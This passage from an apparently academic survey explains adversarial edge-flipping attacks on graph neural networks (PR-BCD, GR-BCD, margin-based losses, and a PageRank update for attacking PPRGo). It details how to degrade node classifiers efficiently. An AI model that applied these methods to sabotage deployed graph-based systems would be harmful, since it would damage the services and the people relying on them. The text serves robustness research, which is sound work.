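At the end, the attacker has to turn the probabilities into a graph in which every edge either exists or does not. Xu and colleagues draw 20 random graphs, flipping each pair with its final probability, and return the most damaging one that meets the budget. When the probabilities sum to the budget $\Delta$, the expected number of flips is also $\Delta$, so about half of the draws exceed the budget and the attacker has to discard them. Geisler and colleagues replace the first draw with a graph made by flipping the $\Delta$ most probable pairs. This guarantees at least one valid result, and they found that it also made the attack stronger.

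This last step can undo some of the damage. Suppose two edges each have a probability of 0.5 and the budget allows one flip. During the search the GNN receives two half-strength messages, but in the final graph it receives one message at full strength. The loss may then be lower than it was during the search. Geisler and colleagues recommend monitoring this difference.

Different versions of the attack also use different settings, so two results labelled PR-BCD can come from rather different searches. By default, PyTorch Geometric runs 125 epochs, of which 100 include resampling. GraphSlim, another library, adapts Geisler and colleagues' code but runs 400 epochs and replaces the plain gradient step with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each variable.

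### What the theory of block coordinate descent does not cover

The name of the attack comes from an older method for problems with too many variables to update at once. In *Efficiency of coordinate descent methods on huge-scale optimization problems*, Nesterov (2010) divided the variables into fixed blocks, updated one randomly chosen block at each step, and proved how quickly this approaches the best solution. The method is most attractive when the gradient for one block takes far less computation than the full gradient. Nesterov tested it on a problem similar to ranking web pages by their links, with up to a million pages, where the derivative for a page depends on only a few links.

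This method would save computation but not memory if it were applied directly to the adjacency matrix. Every block keeps its values after an update, so the attacker would eventually have to store up to $n^2$ values. PR-BCD resets a pair's probability to zero when it drops the pair, so it never stores more than $b$ probabilities.

Nesterov's proofs do not apply to PR-BCD because they assume a convex function and constraints that apply to each block separately. The loss of a GNN is not convex in its edges, so it can have local optima that are worse than the global one. The edge budget applies to all pairs together, so raising one probability can force others down. Richtárik and Takáč (2011) extended the theory to functions with a non-smooth part, but that part also had to be convex and to split into blocks.

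Even where the theory holds, 400 steps would be very few. For constrained problems, Nesterov's bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $N/(N+k)$, where $N$ is the number of blocks and $k$ the number of steps. The node pairs of arXiv fill 1,434 blocks of 10 million pairs each, so after 400 steps the bound would still be at 78% of its starting value. How well PR-BCD works can therefore only be determined by experiment.

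### GR-BCD flips edges outright

Greedy randomized block coordinate descent, or GR-BCD, also uses random blocks but no flip probabilities. In each epoch it computes the gradients for a new block and immediately flips the pairs with the highest values. It divides the budget evenly over the epochs, so on arXiv, 117,000 flips over 500 epochs come to about 233 per epoch.

GR-BCD computes gradients only 500 times, whereas the dense greedy attack would compute them once per flip. However, GR-BCD chooses the 233 flips in an epoch without accounting for how they affect each other, so several may target the same paper when one would have been enough.

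GR-BCD is simpler to run than PR-BCD because it needs no learning rate, projection or final draw, and it also works with a smaller block. PR-BCD's final flips must all come from one block, so $b$ has to exceed $\Delta$. GR-BCD applies its flips to the graph every epoch, so its block only has to hold one epoch's share. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (2023) calls it even more scalable than PR-BCD for this reason. The smallest possible block would make a poor attack, though, because with 233 pairs in the block and 233 flips to make, GR-BCD would flip every pair it drew, whatever the gradient. Geisler and colleagues used the same block sizes for both attacks.

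PR-BCD still requires a block with at least as many edges as the budget allows the attacker to change. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) keeps this requirement when it adapts the attack to networks where two nodes can share several edges.

GR-BCD's main weakness is that it rarely undoes a flip. To do so, it must draw the same pair again, and the pair's gradient must be among the highest in the new block. With blocks of 10 million pairs, a pair flipped in the first epoch has about a 29% chance of being drawn again in the other 499 epochs on arXiv, and less than 0.2% on Products. PR-BCD can lower the probability of any pair in its block at every epoch. Geisler and colleagues found that this flexibility matters most against models other than a plain GCN.

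### Time and memory

The table below compares how the computing resources needed for the global attacks grow. It leaves out those needed to run the GNN itself, which all the gradient attacks share. The last column gives the number of gradient values each attack would compute on arXiv at a relative budget of 0.1, with 500 epochs and blocks of 10 million pairs.

| Attack | Memory | Time | Smallest block | Gradient values on arXiv |
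|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | $b$ | $E \cdot b \log b$ | $\Delta$ | 5 billion |
| GR-BCD | $b$ | $E \cdot b$ | $\Delta / E$ | 5 billion |
| PGD | $n^2$ | $E \cdot n^2$ | – | 14 trillion |
| Greedy FGSM | $n^2$ | $\Delta \cdot n^2$ | – | 3.3 quadrillion |
| DICE | $\Delta$ | $\Delta$ | – | none |

Here $E$ is the number of epochs. PR-BCD has the factor $\log b$ because it sorts the block by probability before resampling. PR-BCD's memory grows roughly in proportion to the number of edges, because the block has to be larger than the budget, which is usually a fraction of the number of edges.

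Geisler and colleagues also measured the cost of PR-BCD against a GCN, this time including the model:

| Network | Block size | Peak memory | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 1 million | 0.34 GB | 0.12 s |
| PubMed | 2.5 million | 0.89 GB | 0.32 s |
| arXiv | 10 million | 4.29 GB | 1.55 s |

Memory and time both grow roughly in proportion to the block size. From Cora ML to arXiv, the block grows by a factor of 10, and memory and time each grow by a factor of about 13. The dense table would grow by a factor of about 3,600. PGD would need around 1 TB of memory on arXiv, more than 200 times as much as PR-BCD.

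Each candidate pair still takes between 340 and 430 bytes of memory, while an entry in a sparse list takes 20. The difference arises because each pair in an undirected graph becomes two entries, and the computer also has to store gradients, intermediate results and the model.

Geisler and colleagues report running times that are hard to reconcile. They give 1.55 seconds per epoch on arXiv, which comes to about 13 minutes for 500 epochs, but elsewhere in the same paper they say that training the GCN and running the 500-epoch attack took less than two minutes altogether. They explain that the longer times include preparation and post-processing and call them slightly more pessimistic, but the difference is at least a factor of six. Even 13 minutes is short for an attack on a network of this size.

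On Products, the GNN becomes the bottleneck. Training it already nearly fills a 32 GB card, and computing gradients for the block takes more memory. Geisler and colleagues fitted the attack onto the card with checkpointing, which saves memory by discarding some intermediate results and recomputing them when backpropagation needs them. They also split some larger operations into chunks.

### How many pairs the attack considers

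A block of 10 million node pairs covers about 0.07% of the pairs on arXiv. If none of a run's 400 blocks overlapped, together they would cover 28% of the pairs on arXiv and 0.13% on Products.

The real shares are lower because blocks overlap by chance and the attack keeps up to half of each one. The code also draws pairs with replacement and then removes duplicates, because drawing without replacement is slow on a graphics card. This leaves about 883,000 distinct pairs in a block of one million on Cora ML, while a block on arXiv loses only a few thousand. In the table below, the lower figure of each range assumes the attack replaces half of the block every time, and the higher figure assumes it replaces the whole block.

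| Network | Node pairs | Block size | Share in one block | Share seen in 400 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 3.9 million | 1 million | 22% | practically all |
| Citeseer | 2.2 million | 1 million | 36% | practically all |
| PubMed | 194 million | 2.5 million | 1.3% | 92–99% |
| arXiv | 14.3 billion | 10 million | 0.07% | 13–24% |
| Products | 3.0 trillion | 10 million | 0.0003% | 0.07–0.13% |

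On the three small networks, PR-BCD samples all or nearly all the pairs at some point, though not all at once. Its good results there therefore provide little evidence about whether it would still work well if it missed most pairs. Sampling every pair on Products would take at least 300,000 blocks, and the running time would again grow with the square of the number of nodes.

Geisler and colleagues tested how block size affects the attack, using a relative budget of 0.1, 50 epochs of resampling followed by 250 of fine-tuning, and five random seeds. On small networks, PR-BCD did about as well as the dense PGD attack over a wide range of block sizes, and sometimes better. Block size mattered more on larger networks, but running more epochs could make up for a smaller block. They conclude that PR-BCD keeps harmful edges once it has found them.

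That conclusion seems reasonable, since extra epochs would help little if the attack kept losing its best candidates. But block size matters more on larger networks, which suggests that missing pairs does weaken the attack. The experiments cannot measure by how much on arXiv, because the dense attack needed for comparison does not fit in memory there.

Other researchers have obtained useful attacks with even lower coverage. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) ran PR-BCD on arXiv with a block of one million pairs and 200 epochs before fixing the block, so the search covered at most 1.4% of the pairs. The attack still eliminated the apparent advantage of a defended model, although the experiment used a single random seed.

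Geisler and colleagues cite DICE as evidence that an attack need not test every possible edge. DICE does some damage with random flips, but much less than the gradient attacks, so its results cannot explain why PR-BCD does well with such a small sample.

A more likely explanation is that many flips are nearly interchangeable, which is plausible given how many candidates each node has. Each pair involves two nodes, so a block of 10 million pairs contains on average 118 possible partners for every paper in arXiv. Over a full run, the attack samples between 22,000 and 41,000 of a paper's 169,342 possible partners. On Products, the attack samples only about one pair in a thousand, but that still includes about 1,600 to 3,300 partners for each product. If the 47 product categories were equally large, that would be at least 35 partners from each category.

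The attacker may need only a few edges to suitable products in another category to make the model misclassify a product. The gradient for a new edge depends on the message that the product at the other end would send, and products with similar features and neighbours send similar messages. The best of 1,600 random partners may therefore do almost as much damage as the best of 2.4 million. This is a conjecture, since the block-size experiments do not measure how quickly the damage falls from the best partner to the next.

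The answer depends on how concentrated the most harmful flips are. Suppose flipping any of the 14 million pairs in the top 0.1% on arXiv would be harmful enough. The attack would find at least 1.8 million of them, far more than the 117,000 it can use. If the damage instead depended on one particular set of 117,000 pairs, the attack would find less than a quarter of them.

Products leaves much less room for choice. A relative budget of 0.1 allows 6.2 million flips there, and the attack examines between two and four billion pairs, so it has to flip at least one in every 650 to use the full budget. The resampling rule also keeps at most five million pairs in the block from one epoch to the next, so the attack cannot carry over a full set of flips until fine-tuning begins.

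Uniform sampling also makes deletions rare. A block of 10 million possible edges contains about 800 existing edges on arXiv and about 200 on Products. Over a full run on Products, the attack samples at most 0.13% of the existing edges, so nearly all its flips have to be insertions. This may matter little if insertions do most of the damage, as they did for Metattack on Cora ML. On arXiv, an attacker who wanted more deletions could put all 1.2 million existing edges into the block and still have room for almost nine million other pairs.

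## Why the usual loss wastes a shared budget

PR-BCD and GR-BCD both follow the gradient of a loss, so the choice of loss determines where the edge flips go. Most global attacks before 2021 maximised cross-entropy (CE), the loss that GNNs usually minimise in training. For a node with correct class $c^*$ it is

$$\text{CE} = -\log p_{c^*}$$

An attacker with a single target can use cross-entropy safely, because it rises exactly when the probability of the correct class falls. A global attacker maximises the average loss over all target nodes and has to divide one budget among them. Geisler and colleagues found that with cross-entropy, much of that budget goes to nodes the model already misclassifies.

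### How the loss can rise while accuracy stays put

The cross-entropy of a misclassified node can rise without limit. Suppose there are two classes and the model gives a node's correct class a probability of 0.3, so the node is already misclassified. Lowering that probability to 0.03 raises the cross-entropy by 2.3 but leaves the accuracy unchanged. Lowering another node's probability from 0.525 to 0.475 raises the cross-entropy by only 0.1 but causes a new misclassification. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would prefer the first change unless it took about 23 times as many flips as the second.

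Geisler and colleagues saw this when they ran the PGD attack on a one-layer GCN with directed edges and a relative budget of 0.01. Each flip affects only one node in this setting, so they could see exactly which nodes the attack had used its budget on. In some runs, accuracy fell during the first epochs and then recovered almost to its original level, while the cross-entropy kept rising. On PubMed, much of the budget went to nodes that the model had misclassified from the start. The effect was weaker with two or three layers and undirected edges, because each flip then affects both ends of the edge and spreads to other nodes.

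The same problem occurs in poisoning attacks. *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) examined graphs that Metattack had altered using cross-entropy. Many nodes had either a very high or a very low probability for their original class, and relatively few were in between. Liu and colleagues concluded that the attack had repeatedly targeted the same weak nodes and left many confident ones alone.

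### Four losses and three nodes

The gradient for an edge has two parts. The first is how far the edge would move a node's logits, which depends on the graph and the model. The second is how much the loss changes when those logits move, which depends on the loss alone. This second part sets how much each node counts when the attacker ranks possible flips. For cross-entropy, the weight on the correct class's logit $z_{c^*}$ is $1 - p_{c^*}$, so it is largest for the nodes the model misclassifies most badly.

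The Carlini-Wagner loss (CW) comes from attacks on image classifiers, and Xu and colleagues adapted it to graphs. In the form that Geisler and colleagues tested, it is

$$\text{CW} = \min\big(\max_{c \neq c^*} z_c - z_{c^*},\; 0\big)$$

This loss is negative while the node is correctly classified and zero once it is misclassified, so the attacker gains nothing by pushing a misclassified node further past the decision boundary.

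Geisler and colleagues proposed two alternatives. Masked cross-entropy (MCE) is the average cross-entropy over $\mathbb{V}^+$, the set of nodes that the model currently classifies correctly:

$$\text{MCE} = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{V}^+|} \sum_{i \in \mathbb{V}^+} -\log p^{(i)}_{c^*}$$

The tanh margin applies the hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, to the difference between the logits:

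$$\text{tanh margin} = \tanh\big(\max_{c \neq c^*} z_c - z_{c^*}\big)$$

It is close to −1 for a node that the model confidently gets right and close to 1 for one that it confidently gets wrong. Its sum over all nodes behaves like a smooth count of errors.

The table below compares the weights for three nodes in a two-class problem. The correct class has a probability of 0.3, 0.525 or 0.9, so its logit minus the other class's logit is −0.85, 0.10 or 2.20. For the tanh margin, the weight is one minus the squared tanh of this difference.

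| Loss | Already wrong (0.3) | Barely right (0.525) | Confidently right (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.70 | 0.475 | 0.10 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Masked cross-entropy, before averaging | 0 | 0.475 | 0.10 |
| Tanh margin | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

The best target is the node at 0.525, since a small perturbation can change its prediction. Cross-entropy instead gives more weight to the node that is already misclassified, and that weight rises from 0.70 to 0.97 as the attack lowers the node's probability from 0.3 to 0.03.

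The Carlini-Wagner loss gives no weight to the misclassified node and equal weight to the other two. The attacker may then use several flips on the node at 0.9 and run out of budget before its prediction changes. Masked cross-entropy and the tanh margin both give the most weight to the node at 0.525.

Geisler and colleagues' criticism of Carlini-Wagner depends on applying it to logits. Xu and colleagues defined their version on probabilities, for which the weights in this example would be 0, 0.50 and 0.18. That version favours the node near the decision boundary, where the prediction changes. It also has a parameter $\kappa$, which lets the attacker keep pushing a node until it is wrong by a chosen margin. Geisler and colleagues set $\kappa$ to zero.

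Liu and colleagues described the bias in terms of probabilities. The derivative of $\log p$ is $1/p$, so a node with a probability of 0.1 counts four times as much as one with 0.4. They removed the bias another way, by dropping the logarithm and minimising the probability of the correct class itself. The weight on the logit becomes $p(1-p)$, or 0.21, 0.25 and 0.09 for the three nodes, which favours the middle less strongly than the tanh margin does.

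With a budget of 5% of the edges, Liu and colleagues' poisoning attack lowered a GCN's accuracy to 71.4% on the Cora network, compared with 75.8% for Metattack, and to 55.8% on Citeseer, compared with 60.4%. But Metattack did more damage to a different GNN, GraphSAGE, on a network of political blogs. These are comparisons between whole attacks, so the loss may not explain all of the difference.

*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* uses the same idea for nodes that can have several labels at once. The usual losses assume that each node belongs to one class, so the paper replaces them with the average of $\sigma((2y-1)z)$ over all nodes and labels. Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $z$ is the logit for a label, and $y$ is 1 if the label applies and 0 if not. Each term is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer for that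 label, so this is in effect Liu and colleagues' loss applied label by label.

### Attacking the cheapest nodes first

Geisler and colleagues required two properties of a loss $\mathcal{L}'$ for global attacks. In terms of the margin $\psi$, they are

$$\text{(I)}\;\; \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}'}{\partial z_{c^*}} = 0 \;\text{ for } \psi < 0 \qquad\quad \text{(II)}\;\; \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}'}{\partial z_{c^*}}\Big|_{\psi_0} < \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}'}{\partial z_{c^*}}\Big|_{\psi_1} \;\text{ for } 0 < \psi_0 < \psi_1$$

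Property I means that misclassified nodes get no weight. Property II means that correctly classified nodes get more weight the closer they are to the decision boundary. The loss rises when the correct class's logit falls, so the derivatives are negative, and a smaller (more negative) derivative is a stronger incentive to attack that node.

Cross-entropy violates property I, and Carlini-Wagner on logits violates property II. Masked cross-entropy satisfies both, but only for two classes. With more classes, two nodes can have the same probability for the correct class but different margins, and masked cross-entropy gives them the same weight. For example, if that probability is 0.4, the margin is 0.05 when two other classes have 0.35 and 0.25, but 0.3 when six other classes have 0.1 each.

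Proposition 1 states why the two properties matter. Suppose the attacker takes the nodes in the order of their weights, changes each prediction in turn and stops when the budget runs out. If the loss has both properties, this produces the largest possible number of errors, provided that two assumptions hold:

1. The attacked nodes do not influence one another.
2. The number of flips needed to change a node's prediction depends only on its margin and grows with it.

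The proof uses an exchange argument. Suppose an optimal plan attacks some node $w$ but leaves out a node $q$ with a smaller margin. Attacking $q$ uses no more of the budget than attacking $w$, by the second assumption, and replacing $w$ with $q$ does not affect any other node, by the first. The exchange therefore keeps the number of errors the same without using more of the budget. Repeating it turns the optimal plan into the one that starts with the smallest margins, so that plan is also optimal.

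Suppose misclassifying each of four nodes takes 1, 2, 4 and 5 edge flips, respectively, and the budget is 7 flips. Attacking the nodes that need 2 and 5 flips uses the whole budget for two errors. Replacing the node that needs 5 flips with the one that needs 1 leaves four flips, which is enough to misclassify a third node.

### How well the two assumptions hold

Geisler and colleagues defend the first assumption for large graphs with small budgets, where only a tiny part of the graph can influence each node. But when the budget is a fraction of the edges, the number of flips per node depends on that fraction and the average degree, not on the size of the graph alone. A relative budget of 0.1 allows 798 flips for the 2,810 nodes of Cora ML, or about 0.28 per node, and about 2.5 per node on Products.

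In a two-layer GCN, an edge flip on Cora ML affects at least the edge's two endpoints and their neighbours, or about 13 nodes on average. With 798 flips, the average node is within reach of nearly four flips. With a relative budget of 0.01, that number falls to about 0.4, so the assumption is much more reasonable.

Flips at the same node can also interact, which a ranking based on separate gradients cannot capture. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) sampled pairs of possible flips at the nodes of Cora ML. For each node, it found several pairs whose flips moved the loss in one direction when made separately and in the other when made together.

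The second assumption ignores the node's degree. Because the GCN weights edges by degree, a new edge counts about four times as much at a node that had one neighbour as at a node that had 50. Two nodes with the same margin can therefore need very different numbers of flips. The attack does take degree into account, because the gradient for each edge depends partly on how far that edge would move the logits.

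At small budgets the assumption matters less. Geisler and colleagues found that a single flip was enough for each of the 22.9% of Cora ML nodes with the lowest margins. The order in which these nodes are attacked makes no difference, and an attacker with a small budget never has to go beyond them. They also state, without a separate proof, a version of the proposition in which the number of flips needed only has to grow with the margin on average.

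Wang, Pang and Dong (2023), in *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses*, still prioritized the nodes that take the fewest edge flips to misclassify, but replaced the margin with a different estimate of that number. They flipped edges at random many times and counted how often the model still classified each node correctly. From this they calculated a robustness certificate, a number of flips that provably cannot change the prediction of a model that takes a majority vote over such random graphs. They then gave nodes with smaller certificates more weight in the loss. This strengthened both the PGD attack and Metattack, which suggests that the margin is not the best available guide to how many flips a node takes.

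Akhondzadeh and colleagues' results are only weak evidence against starting with the easy nodes. Their attack, EvA, is an evolutionary search that needs no gradient. At a relative budget of 0.1, it caused more errors than PR-BCD and used more of its flips on nodes with high margins and high degrees. But any attack that causes more errors has to reach harder nodes once the easy ones run out.

### Why projected attacks need a different loss

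Masked cross-entropy works well in a greedy attack because the flips are permanent. Once a node is misclassified, the attacker can ignore it. If a later flip restores the correct prediction, the node returns to $\mathbb{V}^+$ and counts toward the loss again.

PGD and PR-BCD make flips permanent only at the end. After every gradient step, the projection lowers all flip probabilities by the same amount $\lambda$ to stay within the budget. An edge keeps its probability only if its gradient offsets this decrease. Masked cross-entropy gives no gradient to edges that affect only misclassified nodes, so those edges lose probability.

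Suppose the model misclassifies a node as long as a certain added edge has a weight of at least 0.5. The edge's weight has reached 0.6, and $\lambda$ is 0.05. With no gradient to offset it, the weight falls by $\lambda$ at each step, to 0.55, 0.50 and then 0.45, where the model classifies the node correctly again. The gradient then returns, pushes the weight back above 0.5 and disappears again. The node keeps crossing the decision boundary, and whether it ends up misclassified depends partly on when the attack stops.

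The Carlini-Wagner loss has the same problem because its gradient is also zero for misclassified nodes. In one of Geisler and colleagues' runs, accuracy began to oscillate around 0.7 after about 25 epochs. Cross-entropy avoids this oscillation because misclassified nodes keep a large gradient, but that gradient also makes the attack waste budget on them.

Geisler and colleagues therefore replaced property I with a weaker requirement for projected attacks. The loss should level off as a node becomes confidently misclassified, and its gradient should be strongest near the decision boundary, on both sides. The tanh margin meets these conditions.

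The misclassified node in the three-node example still has a weight of 0.52, which falls to 0.05 when the probability of the correct class reaches 0.1. If the projection pulls a misclassified node back towards the boundary, its gradient grows and pushes it away again. The node can therefore settle at a safe distance from the boundary, where the gradient balances $\lambda$.

### What changing the loss achieved

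Geisler and colleagues compared the losses on all their networks except the two largest. The results below are for a GCN on Cora ML at a relative budget of 0.1. The GCN's accuracy was 0.827 before the attack.

| Loss | Accuracy after greedy attack | Accuracy after PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.736 | 0.720 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.709 | 0.751 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.641 | 0.736 |
| Tanh margin | 0.653 | 0.662 |

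In the greedy attack, masked cross-entropy lowered accuracy by 18.6 percentage points, about twice the 9.1 points for cross-entropy. In PGD, it did slightly less damage than cross-entropy, as expected from the oscillation argument. The tanh margin worked best in PGD, lowering accuracy by 16.5 points compared with 10.7 for cross-entropy, and was nearly as good as masked cross-entropy in the greedy attack. Geisler and colleagues then used masked cross-entropy for greedy attacks, including GR-BCD, and the tanh margin for PGD and PR-BCD.

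Xu and colleagues had earlier compared only cross-entropy and their Carlini-Wagner loss in PGD, and found that the two performed similarly. With 5% of the edges changed, the GCN misclassified 28.0% of the test nodes on Cora with cross-entropy and 27.8% with Carlini-Wagner. On Citeseer, the figures were 36.0% and 37.1%.

The new losses still leave room for improvement. On Cora ML, 798 flips lowered accuracy by 18.6 points, or about 470 additional errors among some 2,500 test nodes. One flip is enough to misclassify each of the nodes with the lowest margins, so about 470 well-chosen flips could have done the same damage if they had not interfered with one another. At a relative budget of 0.01, the greedy attack with masked cross-entropy caused about one error per flip. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that optimising accuracy directly, which is possible with a gradient-free search, works even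 better than the tanh margin.

The ranking can also change at large budgets. On arXiv, the ELU margin loss became slightly stronger than the tanh margin above a relative budget of 0.075. Like Carlini-Wagner, it gives every correctly classified node the same weight, but its gradient fades gradually for misclassified nodes instead of dropping to zero. Geisler and colleagues point out that they attacked only the test nodes of arXiv, 29% of the total, but calculated the budget from all the edges. Each target therefore had about four times the budget it would have had on the small networks.

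With a large budget, the attacker can run out of easy targets, and the tanh margin then gives little guidance on how to attack the rest. It gives a node whose correct class has a probability of 0.99 a weight of only 0.0004, compared with 0.01 for cross-entropy and 1 for the ELU margin. Confident nodes are common, since Liu and colleagues found that most nodes in Cora, Cora ML and Citeseer had a probability above 0.9 before any attack. Geisler and colleagues suggest that with a very large budget it may be better to start with the confident nodes, because those take the most work, but they consider relative budgets above 0.25 unrealistic for most applications.

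The best loss also depends on the model. Geisler and colleagues took flips computed on the plain GCN and tested them against other models on Cora ML. At a relative budget of 0.1, PGD damaged three models designed to resist attacks slightly more with cross-entropy than with the tanh margin. For one of them, accuracy fell to 0.745 with cross-entropy and 0.758 with the tanh margin. One possible reason is that flips that push a node just past the GCN's decision boundary may not fool a different model.

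This problem does not arise with a single target, because the attacker does not have to divide the budget. For their local attacks, Geisler and colleagues use the difference between the logits, without the tanh.

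## Attacking a graph of 111 million nodes

PR-BCD avoids storing a value for every pair of nodes, but it still must run the GNN and backpropagate through it in every epoch. The memory the GNN needs therefore limits the size of the graph. On Papers100M, the features of the 111 million papers take 57 GB and the edge list another 32 GB, before any computation by the model. Geisler and colleagues scaled to this graph by attacking a different kind of model, one node at a time.

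### Why a single target can still require the whole graph

A local attack can need a lot of memory, even though a three-layer GNN uses only the nodes within three steps of its target. One neighbour with a very high degree can put a large part of the network within that distance, as happened with SGA on Products.

Edge insertions make this worse. On Products, a block of 20,000 candidate edges gives the target 20,000 provisional neighbours. Each of these has about 50 neighbours, so the second step reaches about a million products. The third would reach 50 million, about 20 times the number in the network, so the attacker has to process most of the graph to change one prediction.

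An attacker cannot always work in batches, even when the model can. *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes GPR-GAE, a defence that cleans the graph before a classifier uses it and can clean arXiv in batches. A gradient attack on GPR-GAE cannot use these batches, because it has to store a vector for every edge, including the candidates in PR-BCD's block. The paper therefore tests the defence on arXiv only with flips computed on another model. It suggests that the defence's resistance to large-scale attacks could count as an advantage, but more memory or better code might remove that advantage. PyTorch Geometric's version of PR-BCD does not support batching without modification either.

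### Recomputing results instead of storing them

Backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every layer. In *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016) proposed checkpointing as a general way to store fewer of them. Their method divides the layers into segments and stores only each segment's output. When backpropagation reaches a segment, the method recovers the missing results by running that segment forward again from the stored output of the segment before it.

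If $L$ layers are split into $s$ equal segments, memory grows as $L/s + s$, where $L/s is for the segment in use and $s$ is for the stored outputs. This sum is smallest when $s = \sqrt{L}$, so a 100-layer model would hold about 20 layers' results at a time instead of 100. The method needs one extra forward pass, which increases the total time by about a third because a backward pass takes nearly twice as long as a forward one. Chen and colleagues reduced the memory for a 1,000-layer image classifier from 48 GB to 7 GB.

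Dropping whole layers saves little memory in a GCN with only three layers. But most operations in a GNN need only one row of the adjacency matrix at a time, so Geisler and colleagues applied the same idea within each layer, to chunks of nodes. This saved enough memory to run their global attack on Products.

Checkpointing reduces only the memory for intermediate results. The model still needs its inputs, and for Papers100M these come to 89 GB, almost three times what a 32 GB card can hold.

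### PPRGo replaces the layers with one weighted sum

Bojchevski, Gasteiger and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Graph Neural Networks with Approximate PageRank*, designed a model called PPRGo for very large networks. It has two steps. First, a neural network $f_\theta$ turns the features $x_j$ of each node into class scores $H_j = f_\theta(x_j)$, without using the graph. The model then classifies node $i$ from a weighted sum of the scores of $k$ nodes:

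$$\hat y_i = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{j \in N^k(i)} \pi(i)_j\, H_j\Big)$$

The weight $\pi(i)_j$ is the personalized PageRank score of node $j$ for node $i$, which measures how relevant node $j$ is to node $i$. The set $N^k(i)$ contains the $k$ nodes with the highest scores for node $i$.

The score $\pi(i)_j$ is the probability that a random walk starting at node $i$ stops at node $j$. Before each step, the walk stops with probability $\alpha$ (not the learning rate $\alpha$) and otherwise follows a random edge. In the usual definition, the walk jumps back to $i$ instead of stopping, which gives the same scores.

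Dividing each row of the adjacency matrix $A$ by the node's degree gives $D^{-1}A$, the matrix of probabilities for one step. The walk stops after exactly $t$ steps with probability $\alpha(1-\alpha)^t$, so the scores for all starting nodes are

$$\Pi = \alpha \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (1-\alpha)^t (D^{-1}A)^t = \alpha\big(I - (1-\alpha)D^{-1}A\big)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and row $i$ of $\Pi$ is $\pi(i)$. Bojchevski and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.25$ on most networks, which gives an average walk of three steps. Distant nodes can contribute without any additional layers, though their influence shrinks with each step.

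For example, let $\alpha = 1/2$ in a graph of three nodes whose only edges lead from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1. The walk follows the edges, and class scores travel the opposite way, so node 1 receives the scores of node 2. A walk from node 1 stops there with probability 1/2, at node 2 with probability 1/4 and at node 3 with probability 1/8. With the remaining probability of 1/8, it returns to node 1 and starts over. The entries of $\pi(1)$ are therefore in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, which gives $\pi(1) = (4/7,\, 2/7,\, 1/7)$.

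PPRGo's approximation works similarly. It spreads probability outwards from the starting node until the amount left to spread at every node is small relative to that node's degree. This avoids computing the full $n$ by $n$ matrix $\Pi$.

Keeping only $k$ scores per node loses little because a few nodes usually have most of the total score. On a citation network of 12.4 million papers, Bojchevski and colleagues found that the 32 highest scores made up more than half of the total on average, and that accuracy improved little beyond $k = 32$. On the same network, they trained PPRGo and classified all the test papers in under two minutes on one machine. Two other GNNs designed for large graphs had not finished after 24 hours. PPRGo has also run on internal Google networks with billions of nodes, so it is a plausible target for a real attacker.

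### Updating the scores after an edge flip

Changing a node's edges does not change any $H_j$, because those scores depend only on features. It affects the prediction only through the PageRank row $\pi(i)$. To choose edge flips by gradient, the attacker needs a formula for the new row that is differentiable in the flip probabilities.

Suppose the attacker changes only the target's own row of the adjacency matrix, from $A_i$ to $A_i + p$. The entries of $p$ are positive for added edges and negative for removed ones. If the target has degree $d_i$, its step probabilities change by

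$$v = \frac{A_i + p}{d_i + \sum_j p_j} - \frac{A_i}{d_i}$$

The other nodes' step probabilities stay the same, because each row depends only on that node's own edges. If $B = I - (1-\alpha)D^{-1}A$ is the matrix to invert, the new one is $B - (1-\alpha)\,e_i v$, where $e_i$ is a column with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The product of a column and a row is a matrix of rank one, and the Sherman-Morrison formula gives the inverse after such a change without a new inversion:

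$$(B + uw)^{-1} = B^{-1} - \frac{B^{-1}u\; wB^{-1}}{1 + wB^{-1}u}$$

Here $u$ is any column and $w$ any row for which the denominator is not zero. Setting $u = e_i$, $w = -(1-\alpha)v$ and $B^{-1} = \Pi/\alpha$, and keeping only row $i$, gives the target's new scores:

$$\tilde\pi(i) = \pi(i) + \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\Pi_{ii}}{\alpha - (1-\alpha)(v\Pi)_i}\; v\Pi$$

The vector $v\Pi$ adds the PageRank rows of the target's new neighbours and subtracts part of the rows of its old ones, because each old neighbour now gets a smaller share of the walks. The fraction in front of it is the expected number of times a walk in the altered graph leaves the target along one of its edges. This number can exceed 1 because a walk may return and leave again.

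The formula consists of sums, products and divisions, so backpropagation can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each flip probability. The attacker can therefore use the gradient of PPRGo itself, without a surrogate model.

### A check on three nodes

Add an edge from node 1 to node 3 in the example. Node 1 used to send every walk to node 2 and now sends half to each, so $v = (0,\, -1/2,\, 1/2)$. Rows 2 and 3 of $\Pi$ are $(1/7,\, 4/7,\, 2/7)$ and $(2/7,\, 1/7,\, 4/7)$, and half their difference is $v\Pi = (1/14,\, -3/14,\, 1/7)$. The fraction is

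$$\frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac47}{\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac1{14}} = \frac{8}{13}$$

and the new scores are $(4/7,\, 2/7,\, 1/7) + \tfrac{8}{13}\,(1/14,\, -3/14,\, 1/7) = (8/13,\, 2/13,\, 3/13)$. Inverting the new matrix directly gives the same result.

A fractional edge changes the score in the same direction as a full edge, but by less. Giving the new edge a weight of 0.1 raises node 3's score from 0.143 to 0.158, while full weight raises it to 0.231.

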